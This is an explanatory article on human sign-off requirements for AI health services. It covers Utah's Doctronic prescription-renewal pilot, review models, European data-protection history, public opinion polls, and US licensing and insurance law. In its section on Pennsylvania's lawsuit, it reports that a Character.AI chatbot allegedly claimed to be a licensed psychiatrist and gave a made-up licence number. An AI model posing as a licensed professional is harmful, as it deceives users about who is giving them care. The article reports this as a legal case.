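# Human sign-off requirements for AI products handling health, safety or personal data

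## What is human sign-off?

Human sign-off is the approval of an AI system's output, before it takes effect, by a person with the authority to change or reject it. A physician gives sign-off when she reads a prescription drafted by software and then releases it to the pharmacy. So does a bank officer who checks a proposed loan refusal before the applicant hears of it, or a security operator who looks at a camera's weapon alert before calling the police. The person who gives or refuses approval is the reviewer, often a licensed professional. An override occurs when the reviewer changes or rejects the output.

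Human sign-off requires a person who has the authority to refuse an AI system's output and who reviews it before it takes effect. A clerk who can only click "accept" does not give sign-off, because the clerk cannot refuse. A doctor who reads the file the morning after the output takes effect may still do some good, but she is too late to sign off. Human oversight is a wider term. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This can happen before launch, while the system runs, or after a decision. The EDPS considers oversight while the system runs the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

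### One renewal, step by step

Doctronic, a US company, runs an AI service in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. The service operates in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary, supervised arrangement in which a regulator relaxes certain rules so that a company can test a product. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers Doctronic and pilots by three other companies in the state. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out Doctronic's terms in enough detail to follow a single request through the service. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

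Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on the agreement's list of permitted medicines, and has no refills left. She opens an account, and an outside company verifies her identity. She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and name, and matches the name to her identity. The service then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of what US pharmacies have dispensed. If those records contain a newer prescription with a different dose, the service escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician. Escalation means that the system sends a case to a person because a rule requires it, the confidence score is low or the user asks for it.

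If the records match, the software interviews the patient. The agreement lists eight matters to cover:

- the exact drug, dose and schedule
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- side effects
- interactions with her other medicines and supplements
- recent changes in her health, including whether she has had the laboratory tests she was due
- allergies
- symptoms

The software then applies clinical guidelines and proposes a decision, which may be a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change the treatment plan, and it must escalate any case that is complex or falls outside the guidelines.

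The sign-off comes at this point, when a physician reads the case and approves or refuses the renewal before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist receives the prescription labeled as AI-generated and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. The agreement requires this sign-off for the first 250 patients, and Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing cases this way in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians are to review every decision after the fact. After that, they are to check 5–10% of renewals each month.

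### Five places for a person

A person can stand at five points on this path. They differ most in what happens when nobody does anything.

| Position | When the person acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Before the output takes effect, on every case | The output never takes effect |
| Chance to veto | In a window before the output takes effect | The output takes effect |
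| After-the-fact review | After release, on every case | The output stands |
| Sampling audit | After release, on a chosen share of cases | The output stands |
| Appeal | When the user objects | The output stands |

Only approval before release can stop every error before it reaches the patient, and whether it does depends on what the reviewer can see. For blood-pressure drugs, the reviewer needs to see kidney function, electrolytes (salts such as potassium, which some of these drugs disturb) and the trend in blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a dispensing record does not reliably contain any of this, because it shows little more than which drugs the patient collected. For chlorthalidone, one of these drugs, the Office therefore proposed that Doctronic have a recent blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill,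 and that the patient see a physician at about day 90.

Approval also fails when the reviewer barely looks at the request. The same memorandum describes primary care, where a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to recent tests, though there is little national data on how closely clinicians look. So it is often fairer to compare an AI renewal with sign-off to a hurried human renewal than to a full consultation. Requiring approval also means that a patient who has run out of tablets has to wait until the reviewer is free.

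A veto removes the wait for approval but treats silence as consent. The pharmacist has something close to a veto. She can stop a renewal that looks wrong, and she may know the patient's other medicines or even the patient. But the agreement doesn't require her to approve each case a second time, and she may never see the kidney tests. A veto works against errors that an attentive person can see while there is still time to object.

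Reviewing an output after it takes effect can catch the same errors as prior approval, but later. The delay matters most when the output can't be reversed. A physician who finds on Tuesday that Monday's prescription renewal was a mistake can still call the patient before they take most of the 90-day supply. But nobody can take back a dose that has already done harm, or a medical record sent to the wrong person.

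Sampling audits, by contrast, estimate how often the system goes wrong. They do little for the individual patient, whose case would go unread 90–95% of the time at the rates in the Doctronic agreement. They can also miss rare faults entirely. If the software wrongly renewed 10 prescriptions out of 1,000 in a month, a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten, and a 5% sample about a 60% chance.

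An appeal puts the burden of spotting a mistake on the user. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point, which helps someone whom the software has wrongly refused, but not a patient who gets the tablets she wanted and does not know that her kidneys are failing. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave describes the same problem in lending in *Minding the machine* (2000). A bank's program offers an applicant a loan on terms that please him, so he has no reason to complain, even though the program ignored facts that would have earned him a larger loan and easier repayments.

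Services can combine these positions or move from one to another. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out Utah's three-phase plan for Doctronic: approval before transmission, then review soon after issue, then random sampling. Every renewal has sign-off only in the first phase. Patients and pharmacists can call in a physician during all three.

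### Disclosure, monitoring and testing

Companies often present three other safeguards alongside sign-off, and none of them puts a person between an output and the user.

Disclosure means telling users that AI is involved. Before Doctronic's software discusses a renewal, the company must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, how her data will be used and where she can complain. She must acknowledge this notice and can then decide whether to continue, but she cannot tell from it whether her renewal is safe.

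Monitoring covers the system as a whole. Doctronic uses a second language model to grade all patient conversations and automated alerts to flag dangerous drug combinations. It also sends the state monthly reports that include agreement rates, the share of cases in which the physician reached the same decision as the AI. About three months into the pilot, the state had received two reports and knew of no serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Figures like these can justify changing or closing a service, but they come too late to help the patients whose cases they include, unless an alert triggers an escalation.

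Testing before launch measures a system's average performance. Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone encounters, in which its system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and the encounters concerned new complaints, whereas the Utah service renews prescriptions. Even a study that perfectly matched the service could only have estimated how often errors would occur. A physician would still have had to read a patient's file to know whether that patient's renewal was an error.

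### Supervision in the licensed professions

Sign-off is much older than AI. The state permits licensed professionals to do work that it forbids to others, such as prescribing, and it can withdraw that permission. The chief legal worry in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note on the Utah pilot, is that the software practises medicine when it makes clinical judgments and prescribes. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

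Professionals with more authority have long approved work done by people with less. Physicians supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and in some settings must co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that these colleagues or junior doctors propose. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Google system modelled on this arrangement. The AI interviews the patient but must not give any individual diagnosis or advice. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision, as a supervisor would for an assistant's. Vedadi and colleagues found no standard protocol for supervising human assistants,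 and practice varies by country and individual preference, so they designed the fixed stopping point between interview and advice themselves.

Doctors also defend the signature as a chance to reconsider a treatment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this argument when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, writing that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. But the rule that refills need a prescriber's authorisation has long had exceptions. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without it, usually for 30 days.

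The law regulates products separately from the people it licenses. The central term in product law is "medical device", meaning a product, which can be software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Regulators such as the FDA can require evidence about a device before the maker sells it. They assess the product in general, so a hospital may lawfully buy an AI device and still need a physician to approve its output for each patient.

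### Europe's distrust of decisions by machine alone

A similar requirement developed in European data protection law out of concern about linking public files. In 1974 the French press revealed SAFARI, a government project to use the social security number as a single identifier across all public files, which would have made them easy to link. According to CNIL's *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980), the first report of France's data protection authority, the government responded by temporarily requiring the prime minister's permission for new links between files. It also appointed a commission, whose 1975 report helped to shape the French law of January 1978.

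Article 2 of that law, whose final wording is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), does not let courts base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile at all. Public offices and private companies may use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis for a decision. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The 1978 law already contained two of the five positions in outline: a person in the decision and an appeal for the user. The rule on courts is now Article 47, and *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022) treats it as France's main guarantee against justice by algorithm.

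Few countries copied the French rule until the European Community put a version of it into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which Bygrave traces to the French law. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects on them and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. People could invoke this right, but member states did not have to ban such decisions. The article allowed exceptions, subject to safeguards, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

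When the European Commission drafted the rule, it wanted people to have a part in decisions that matter to them, and not be judged on their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that officials would give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and would abdicate responsibility. Psychologists now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

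Read literally, the term "solely automated decision" would cover nothing, since people write every program. Bygrave therefore argues for a practical reading, in which a decision is solely automated if no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome, even when it is issued in an official's name. In current usage, the term means a decision about a person in which no human being has meaningful involvement. The EDPS applies the same reasoning to an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is Durham, England, where a program began scoring suspects' risk of reoffending in 2017. Police officers made the final decision on custody but often followed the score.

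## Why do people want a human to approve AI outputs?

In Nolan's *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to the Utah pilot because medicine is "about judgment, context, and accountability". His phrase covers three of the usual reasons for wanting sign-off: a reviewer can catch errors, may have information about the case that the system lacks, and can answer for the result. The people affected also want someone to argue with when a decision goes against them, and they may trust an output more once a professional has approved it. Only some of these reasons depend on the AI making more mistakes than the reviewer.

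### Catching errors

Patients have trouble catching medical errors themselves. Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, had 300 people judge medical answers that came either from doctors on an online health platform or from a language model. Physicians had graded the model's answers as accurate or inaccurate. The participants could not tell the doctors' answers from the model's, and on average they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Newer models make fewer errors, but readers without medical training still have little way to recognize them.

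*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. This figure relies on users' own judgment, so it excludes any unsafe advice they didn't recognize and may include some advice that was safe.

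A qualified reviewer lowers the error rate only if she corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils correct ones. Suppose software handles 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong. A physician reviews them all, corrects half of the errors, and wrongly changes one in 200 of the correct decisions. She removes 10 errors and adds about 5, which leaves about 15. Now suppose better software gets only 2 wrong. The same physician removes 1 error and still adds about 5, which raises the total from 2 to about 6. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still improve its results if her mistakes fall on different cases. But as the software improves, she has to become much more reluctant to overrule it.

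This sum counts all errors equally, though patients would consider some worse than others. Refusing a sound renewal may lead to a phone call and a day's wait, while granting a wrong one can injure someone. A reviewer who refuses too often may therefore be worth having.

Whyte adds that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. This is a fair point, since Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year, though tired doctors' errors also add up across many patients. Software fails differently from doctors, because one faulty rule about a drug can cause errors for every patient who takes it. A reviewer who sees the same odd decision three times in a week might notice the problem.

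### Knowing what the system does not

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and asked them to choose their worries about particular uses of AI from a list. For AI that assesses loan applicants, 59% worried that it would not account for individual differences, as did 60% for AI that assesses welfare claims. This worry was not among the three most common for AI that reads cancer scans. The lists differed between uses, but the pattern is plausible because most of what matters in a scan is in the image, while a claimant's file may not include the reason they missed an appointment.

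A reviewer who knows relevant facts that the software lacks can justify sign-off, even if she would be less accurate than the software given the same files. Often she has no such facts, so if context is the reason for sign-off, it matters a good deal who signs. A family doctor may remember that a patient stopped taking a drug last year because it made him faint, but a physician hired by a company to clear a queue of requests has roughly the same information as the software.

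Developers can also supply some of the missing facts, for instance by putting a recent blood test on file, as Utah's AI office proposed for one blood-pressure drug. They will find it harder to supply a fact that nobody thought to ask for. Whyte argues that even routine care requires recognising when a case "isn't routine at all". A reviewer can do this if she speaks to the patient or at least reads the whole conversation, but she can hardly do it from a one-line summary.

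### Someone to hold responsible

In the same UK survey, 50% of respondents worried about who would be accountable for mistakes when AI assesses cancer risk from a scan, and 66% when it drives a car. Sign-off links each output to a named person. That person can explain the decision to the patient, and a licensing board can discipline her if she was careless. Better software does not weaken this reason much, because the few people it still harms will want someone to be accountable.

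Accountability need not come from someone who read the patient's case beforehand. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers its AI and says that this holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. If a company accepts responsibility for every output, an injured patient can pursue the company, which has more power than any single reviewer to fix the fault. But insurance that pays for harm doesn't give the patient an explanation.

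Requiring a signature can even make it less clear who is responsible for errors. A physician who approves hundreds of renewals a day takes the blame for errors she had little chance of finding, while the company that set her pace can cite her approval in its defense.

### Someone to argue with

People's wish to contest a decision depends even less on accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute told survey respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, though it may not always be possible to explain how. Only 8% then said that accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% wanted every decision explained and 37% thought humans should make these decisions. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appealing its decisions, second only to laws and regulation at 72%.

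But people who would benefit from an appeal often do not file one. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, 21% of privately insured, working-age US adults said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a relative. Where the insurer had refused prior authorisation, 41% said the refusal delayed care and 28% said a health problem got worse. Only about half of those who faced a refusal appealed, according to California Insider's *Americans With Health Insurance Still Worry About Paying for Care*. The survey covered all refusals, whether or not AI played a part, but using AI to speed up decisions would not make it easier for sick people to handle the paperwork of an appeal.

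The case for having a person approve an insurer's AI decisions before they go out is stronger for refusals than for approvals, because a wrong refusal may leave a patient untreated, while a wrongly paid claim loses the insurer money. With prescriptions, however, a wrong approval is often the greater danger.

Patients also seem to want a person they can discuss the AI's answer with. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports that disagreements between a chatbot and a patient's physician were uncommon, and that few patients sided with the chatbot when they occurred. Most asked for clarification, reread the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or consulted another physician.

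### What the polls measure

Trust is a weaker reason to require human approval than the others, because a professional's name can increase trust without improving the output. Companies still need trust to attract customers, and doctors need it so that patients take their medicine.

Several recent polls are relevant to this question. In the United States, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, and Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) distinguishes between medical tasks. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) repeated a poll it first commissioned in 2024. YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance* followed lawsuits that accuse three large insurers of using AI to guide or automate refusals. In Britain, *Public trust in AI for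 public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) covers a poll for the innovation charity Nesta.

| Source | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yam and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | How important is it that a provider tells you about using AI in your care? | 72% extremely or very important |
| Yam and colleagues | Same | Should a provider tell you if AI orders prescription refills? | 64% yes, 25% no |
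| Yam and colleagues | Same | Would you like more say over the use of AI in your care? | 63% want more, 21% comfortable as is |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, May 2026 | For which tasks would you trust only a human provider, as against an AI agent? | Adjusting medicines 62.9%, interpreting lab results or records 50.9%, dietary advice 31.8% |
| Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center | 1,007 US adults, January 2026 | Are you open to AI as part of your care? | 42% yes, down from 52% in 2024 |
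| YouGov | 1,181 insured US adults, March 2025 | Do you trust AI to evaluate and approve insurance claims? | 30% trust, 55% distrust |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, October–November 2024 | Are you comfortable with AI making decisions that affect your life? | 63% not comfortable |
| Horton | More than 2,000 UK adults, 2025 | Do you trust the public sector to use AI responsibly? | 40% yes |

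None of these questions covers sign-off. Pew asked about disclosure and control, and Verasight made people choose between a human provider and an AI agent, with no option for an agent whose work a human approves. Many people may not think of that option either. In Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, a study of job seekers' views for the UK's data protection regulator, participants often thought of a decision as either human or fully automated.

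Surveys that offer the option of combining AI with human judgment find it popular. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) includes nine studies of cancer patients, most of which found that a majority favored physicians using AI as a support. In one of them, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a physician alone or AI alone. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe about documents that explain clinical trials. The share of patients with some or a lot of trust was 43.4% for AI-written documents that no human had reviewed, 74.7% for AI-written documents that a human had reviewed, and 85.6% for documents that humans wrote without AI.

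### What a doctor's name changes

Experiments make the benefit of review look smaller. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read the same four medical questions and answers, on topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. A third were told the answers came from a doctor, a third from an AI chatbot, and the rest from a chatbot working with a doctor. In the second experiment, this last group was told that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers.

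Participants found the doctor's answers more reliable and more empathetic, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Answers from AI and a doctor together scored no better than those from AI alone. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice if AI had played any part in it. But when they could save a link to the fictitious platform, 19.3% did so for the doctor, 18.5% for the chatbot and 22.9% for the chatbot with a doctor's review. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

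Edwards and colleagues may have found a different result from Reis and colleagues because they asked the question differently. Patients in the Edwards study rated all three arrangements, so they could see that one had a human check and another did not. Each participant in the Reis study saw only one label, as a customer of a single service would, and may have noticed the word "AI" more than the mention of a doctor. If so, the label "reviewed by a doctor" helps a company most when customers compare its service with one that has no such review.

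Later experiments similarly find that people rate advice lower when they think it comes from AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 US adults to rate the credibility of advice on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.53 when the advice was attributed to a human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for a specialised "AI nurse". The gap was about as large between advice that matched common sense (3.46) and advice that didn't (3.12), although both kinds were accurate. People may therefore distrust a correct but surprising answer regardless of who approves it.

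How well a message is written can matter more to patients than whether it is labelled as AI-written. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all of them patients of Duke University's health system, in late 2023. Respondents were more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human-written ones, by 0.30 points out of five. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, so an openly AI-written reply would still score slightly higher than a doctor's own. Respondents minded the AI label at least as much when the message concerned a routine refill request as when it concerned a possible cancer.

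How the reviewer works also affects trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked Germans to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first of two experiments, trust averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features in the images. In the second, that gap disappeared if the doctor studied the images before looking at the AI's suggestion. In their comments, many participants explained that they feared a wrong suggestion would sway her. Participants' willingness to follow her advice did not differ significantly in either experiment.

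*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people still want a clinician involved when they believe the AI is better than the doctor. Respondents chose between hypothetical medical visits, and a clinician's involvement made them about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. An AI that performed as well as a general practitioner added about 19 points, one at specialist level 25, and one above specialist level 32.5. Respondents thus valued excellent performance more than a clinician's involvement. But if the effects simply add up, they would on average prefer a clinician with an AI at general-practitioner level to a better-than-specialist AI on its own.

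Australian women were more resistant to replacing humans with AI in breast screening, where two human readers normally examine each scan. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, they would accept AI in place of one reader if results came 10 days sooner, but would want results 39 days sooner if AI replaced both. The usual wait is 14 days, so faster results alone could not persuade them. They would also wait a week for a 5% gain in accuracy, so greater accuracy might persuade some of them, but at that rate the gain would have to be implausibly large.

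### What people do without a reviewer

Outside experiments, many people act on AI health advice that nobody has approved. In the Ohio State poll, 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional, although only 42% were open to AI in their care. Among the recent users of AI health information in Gallup's survey, 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, yet 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider.

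Some people also share personal data with AI tools despite worrying about privacy. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information.

People who use AI for health advice may still want a human to review it. In KFF's poll, speed was the most common major reason for turning to AI, given by 65% of users, but 19% said they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. People who use a chatbot because they can't pay for a doctor may prefer to see one.

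### The case against requiring approval

These users' situation is also the best argument against a general sign-off requirement. When software makes fewer errors than the reviewer, the main reasons for her to approve every case are the context she might add and the reassurance her approval gives. But she may not have that context, and the reassurance may not last. Accountability and a right to contest outputs can exist without case-by-case approval. Any added context and reassurance must be weighed against the wait, the fee and the clinician's time.

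Utah's officials hoped their pilot would lower costs, prevent lapses in medication and relieve doctors, particularly in rural areas where there are too few. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said a patient could have a prescription ready at the pharmacy less than 30 minutes after opening the conversation. Requiring a physician's approval adds a wait and the cost of her time, and routine renewals leave her less time for patients whom software cannot treat.

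For a patient with no doctor, an unreviewed service should be compared with no service or with a general chatbot. In Gallup's survey, 61% of recent users had asked a general tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot. A costly approval rule for specialised health services could push more people towards tools that have no reviewer and no access to their records. This argument is stronger for advice than for prescriptions, which general chatbots can't issue.

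The access argument assumes that AI fills a gap in care, but sometimes it replaces care that was available. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice, the same share as had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit. Patients without a doctor are also the least likely to have anyone who would spot a mistake later, so an unreviewed service exposes them to more risk even though it helps them most.

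Verasight's respondents were about twice as likely to insist on a human for adjusting medicines as for dietary advice. A sign-off requirement could reflect this difference by varying with the stakes. Requiring a signature for both would use clinicians' limited time where few people want it.

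## Which AI health services need a professional's approval?

Whether a health AI service in the US needs a professional's sign-off depends on what it does, who runs it and where the patient lives. US law has no general rule requiring a professional to approve what a health AI produces. Federal law covers some uses and state law covers others. Tanner reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) that states enacted 33 health AI laws from January through July 2026.

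Four kinds of law can require or encourage a professional's review of AI health services. State licensing law reserves certain acts for people, and insurance law stops insurers from letting software alone refuse coverage. Federal device law makes it easier to sell software that advises a clinician than software that advises a patient. A few recent statutes deal directly with AI in clinics and hospitals.

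### Licensing law

Under California's Medical Practice Act, only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine. AI therefore may not diagnose or treat a patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). California also requires an appropriate examination and a medical reason before anyone prescribes. Neither rule mentions approving an AI's output, but together they mean that software may take the patient's history and draft the prescription, and a licensed person must decide whether to issue it.

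The Act lets physicians use AI tools to do this. They do not have to see the patient in person or talk with the patient in real time, as long as their work meets the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances. A physician in California could therefore approve renewals from a queue. If she approved them carelessly, the board would judge her by the same standard as a physician who used no software.

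Texas's SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient they are using it and review all records created with AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

Federal drug law relies on state licences too. A pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and the states decide who qualifies. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify if both the state and the FDA had authorised it. Delaware, by contrast, barred nonhuman entities in April 2026 from being licensed as physicians, physician assistants or nurses, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Legislators in Idaho and Iowa proposed a new licence for autonomous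 AI providers, with its own supervisory board, but both legislatures adjourned for the year without adopting it. Utah has no such licence, but it waives specific rules for individual companies.

### Rules about what an AI calls itself

Some laws govern how an AI health product presents itself without requiring a professional to approve its output. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) forbids AI products to use terms that imply a licensed person is providing the advice or care, and each use of such a term is a separate violation. A chatbot could comply with AB 489 without a clinician ever seeing a conversation, as long as it presented itself plainly as software. If it introduced itself as a registered nurse, it would break the law even if all its answers were correct.

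Under another California law, AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so in the message and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). Clinics have some reason to choose review, because patients in the Duke University survey were slightly less satisfied with replies that named AI as the author, but disclosure costs much less.

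Pennsylvania is testing whether it can enforce medical licensing law against a chatbot's developer. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) explains that the state is suing under its Medical Practice Act, which lets it ask a court to stop the conduct without proving that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health wrote. A win would give states a way to act against general chat products not sold as medical services.

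### Therapy, where approval may not be enough

Illinois has gone further than requiring sign-off. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, also known as HB 1806, has applied since August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and it divides their use of AI into three groups of tasks:

- They may use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping therapy notes, provided they take full responsibility for it. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first give written consent.
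- They may let AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations only if they review and approve them.
- They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or hold therapeutic conversations with clients.

A counsellor in Chicago may sign a treatment plan that software drafted, but she is not allowed to have the software talk a client through panic attacks between sessions, even if she reads every transcript the next morning.

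Whether the ban covers a product depends heavily on how the company presents it. The Act defines therapeutic communication as taking place "in a clinical or professional setting", and it exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. The ban probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that comforts a user, but a company that advertised much the same conversation as therapy would risk a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, and the American Medical Association interprets the Act as not applying to them.

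In 2026, Colorado and Maine adopted restrictions like those of Illinois. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve any mental health service that uses AI. Nevada bans AI from providing anything that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Utah relies mainly on disclosure and privacy rules. The supplier of a mental health chatbot there must tell users that it is not human, but no clinician has to approve what it writes.

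These laws are hard to justify by error rates alone, because they would still apply to a chatbot that outperformed the average counsellor. The Illinois legislature's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified people deliver therapy. Anyone who accepts that purpose may reasonably want the ban, but people who care mainly about access will object that it leaves those who have no counsellor confiding in a general chatbot.

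### Insurance law

Insurance law comes closest to a plain sign-off requirement, but it usually applies only when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Most of the rules concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides, before a patient receives care, whether to pay for it.

California's SB 1120, an early example in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans and disability insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care solely on the basis of AI. A licensed professional must still make an individual determination for each member, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes. That professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. If the law didn't cover delays, an insurer could use software to keep asking for more paperwork indefinitely instead of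 refusing a request.

Washington, Alabama and Indiana passed laws in 2026. Washington's SB 5395 resembles California's law and also makes insurers report how many prior authorisation requests they denied with the help of AI. Alabama's SB 63 requires insurers to certify each year that their AI does not rely on group data, does not discriminate and is checked periodically for accuracy.

Indiana's HB 1271 requires human involvement in downcoding, a less visible kind of refusal in which an insurer treats a claim as a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed for. The patient has already had the care, so the doctor or hospital loses the money. The law also bars providers from submitting claims prepared by AI unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them.

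Many older Americans receive their federal health insurance through private Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules allow these plans to use AI to assist with prior authorisation, but the tool must take account of the individual patient's condition and her physician's recommendations, as Silverboard and colleagues explain. Medicare's regulations separately require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the plan issues it.

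| Rule | Decisions it covers | Who must review them | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care | A licensed physician or other qualified health professional | Approve requests; assist the reviewer |
| Washington SB 5395 | Denying, delaying or limiting care in prior authorisation | A licensed or qualified health professional | Approve requests; assist the reviewer |
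| Alabama SB 63 | Denying prior authorisation or coverage | A human reviewer | Approve requests; assist the reviewer |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Downcoding a claim | A health professional who reviews the medical record | Pay claims as billed; assist the reviewer |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusing care as medically unnecessary | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Approve requests; assist the reviewer |
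| Texas SB 815 | Any adverse determination | People only; an automated system may not make even part of the decision | Administrative support; fraud detection |

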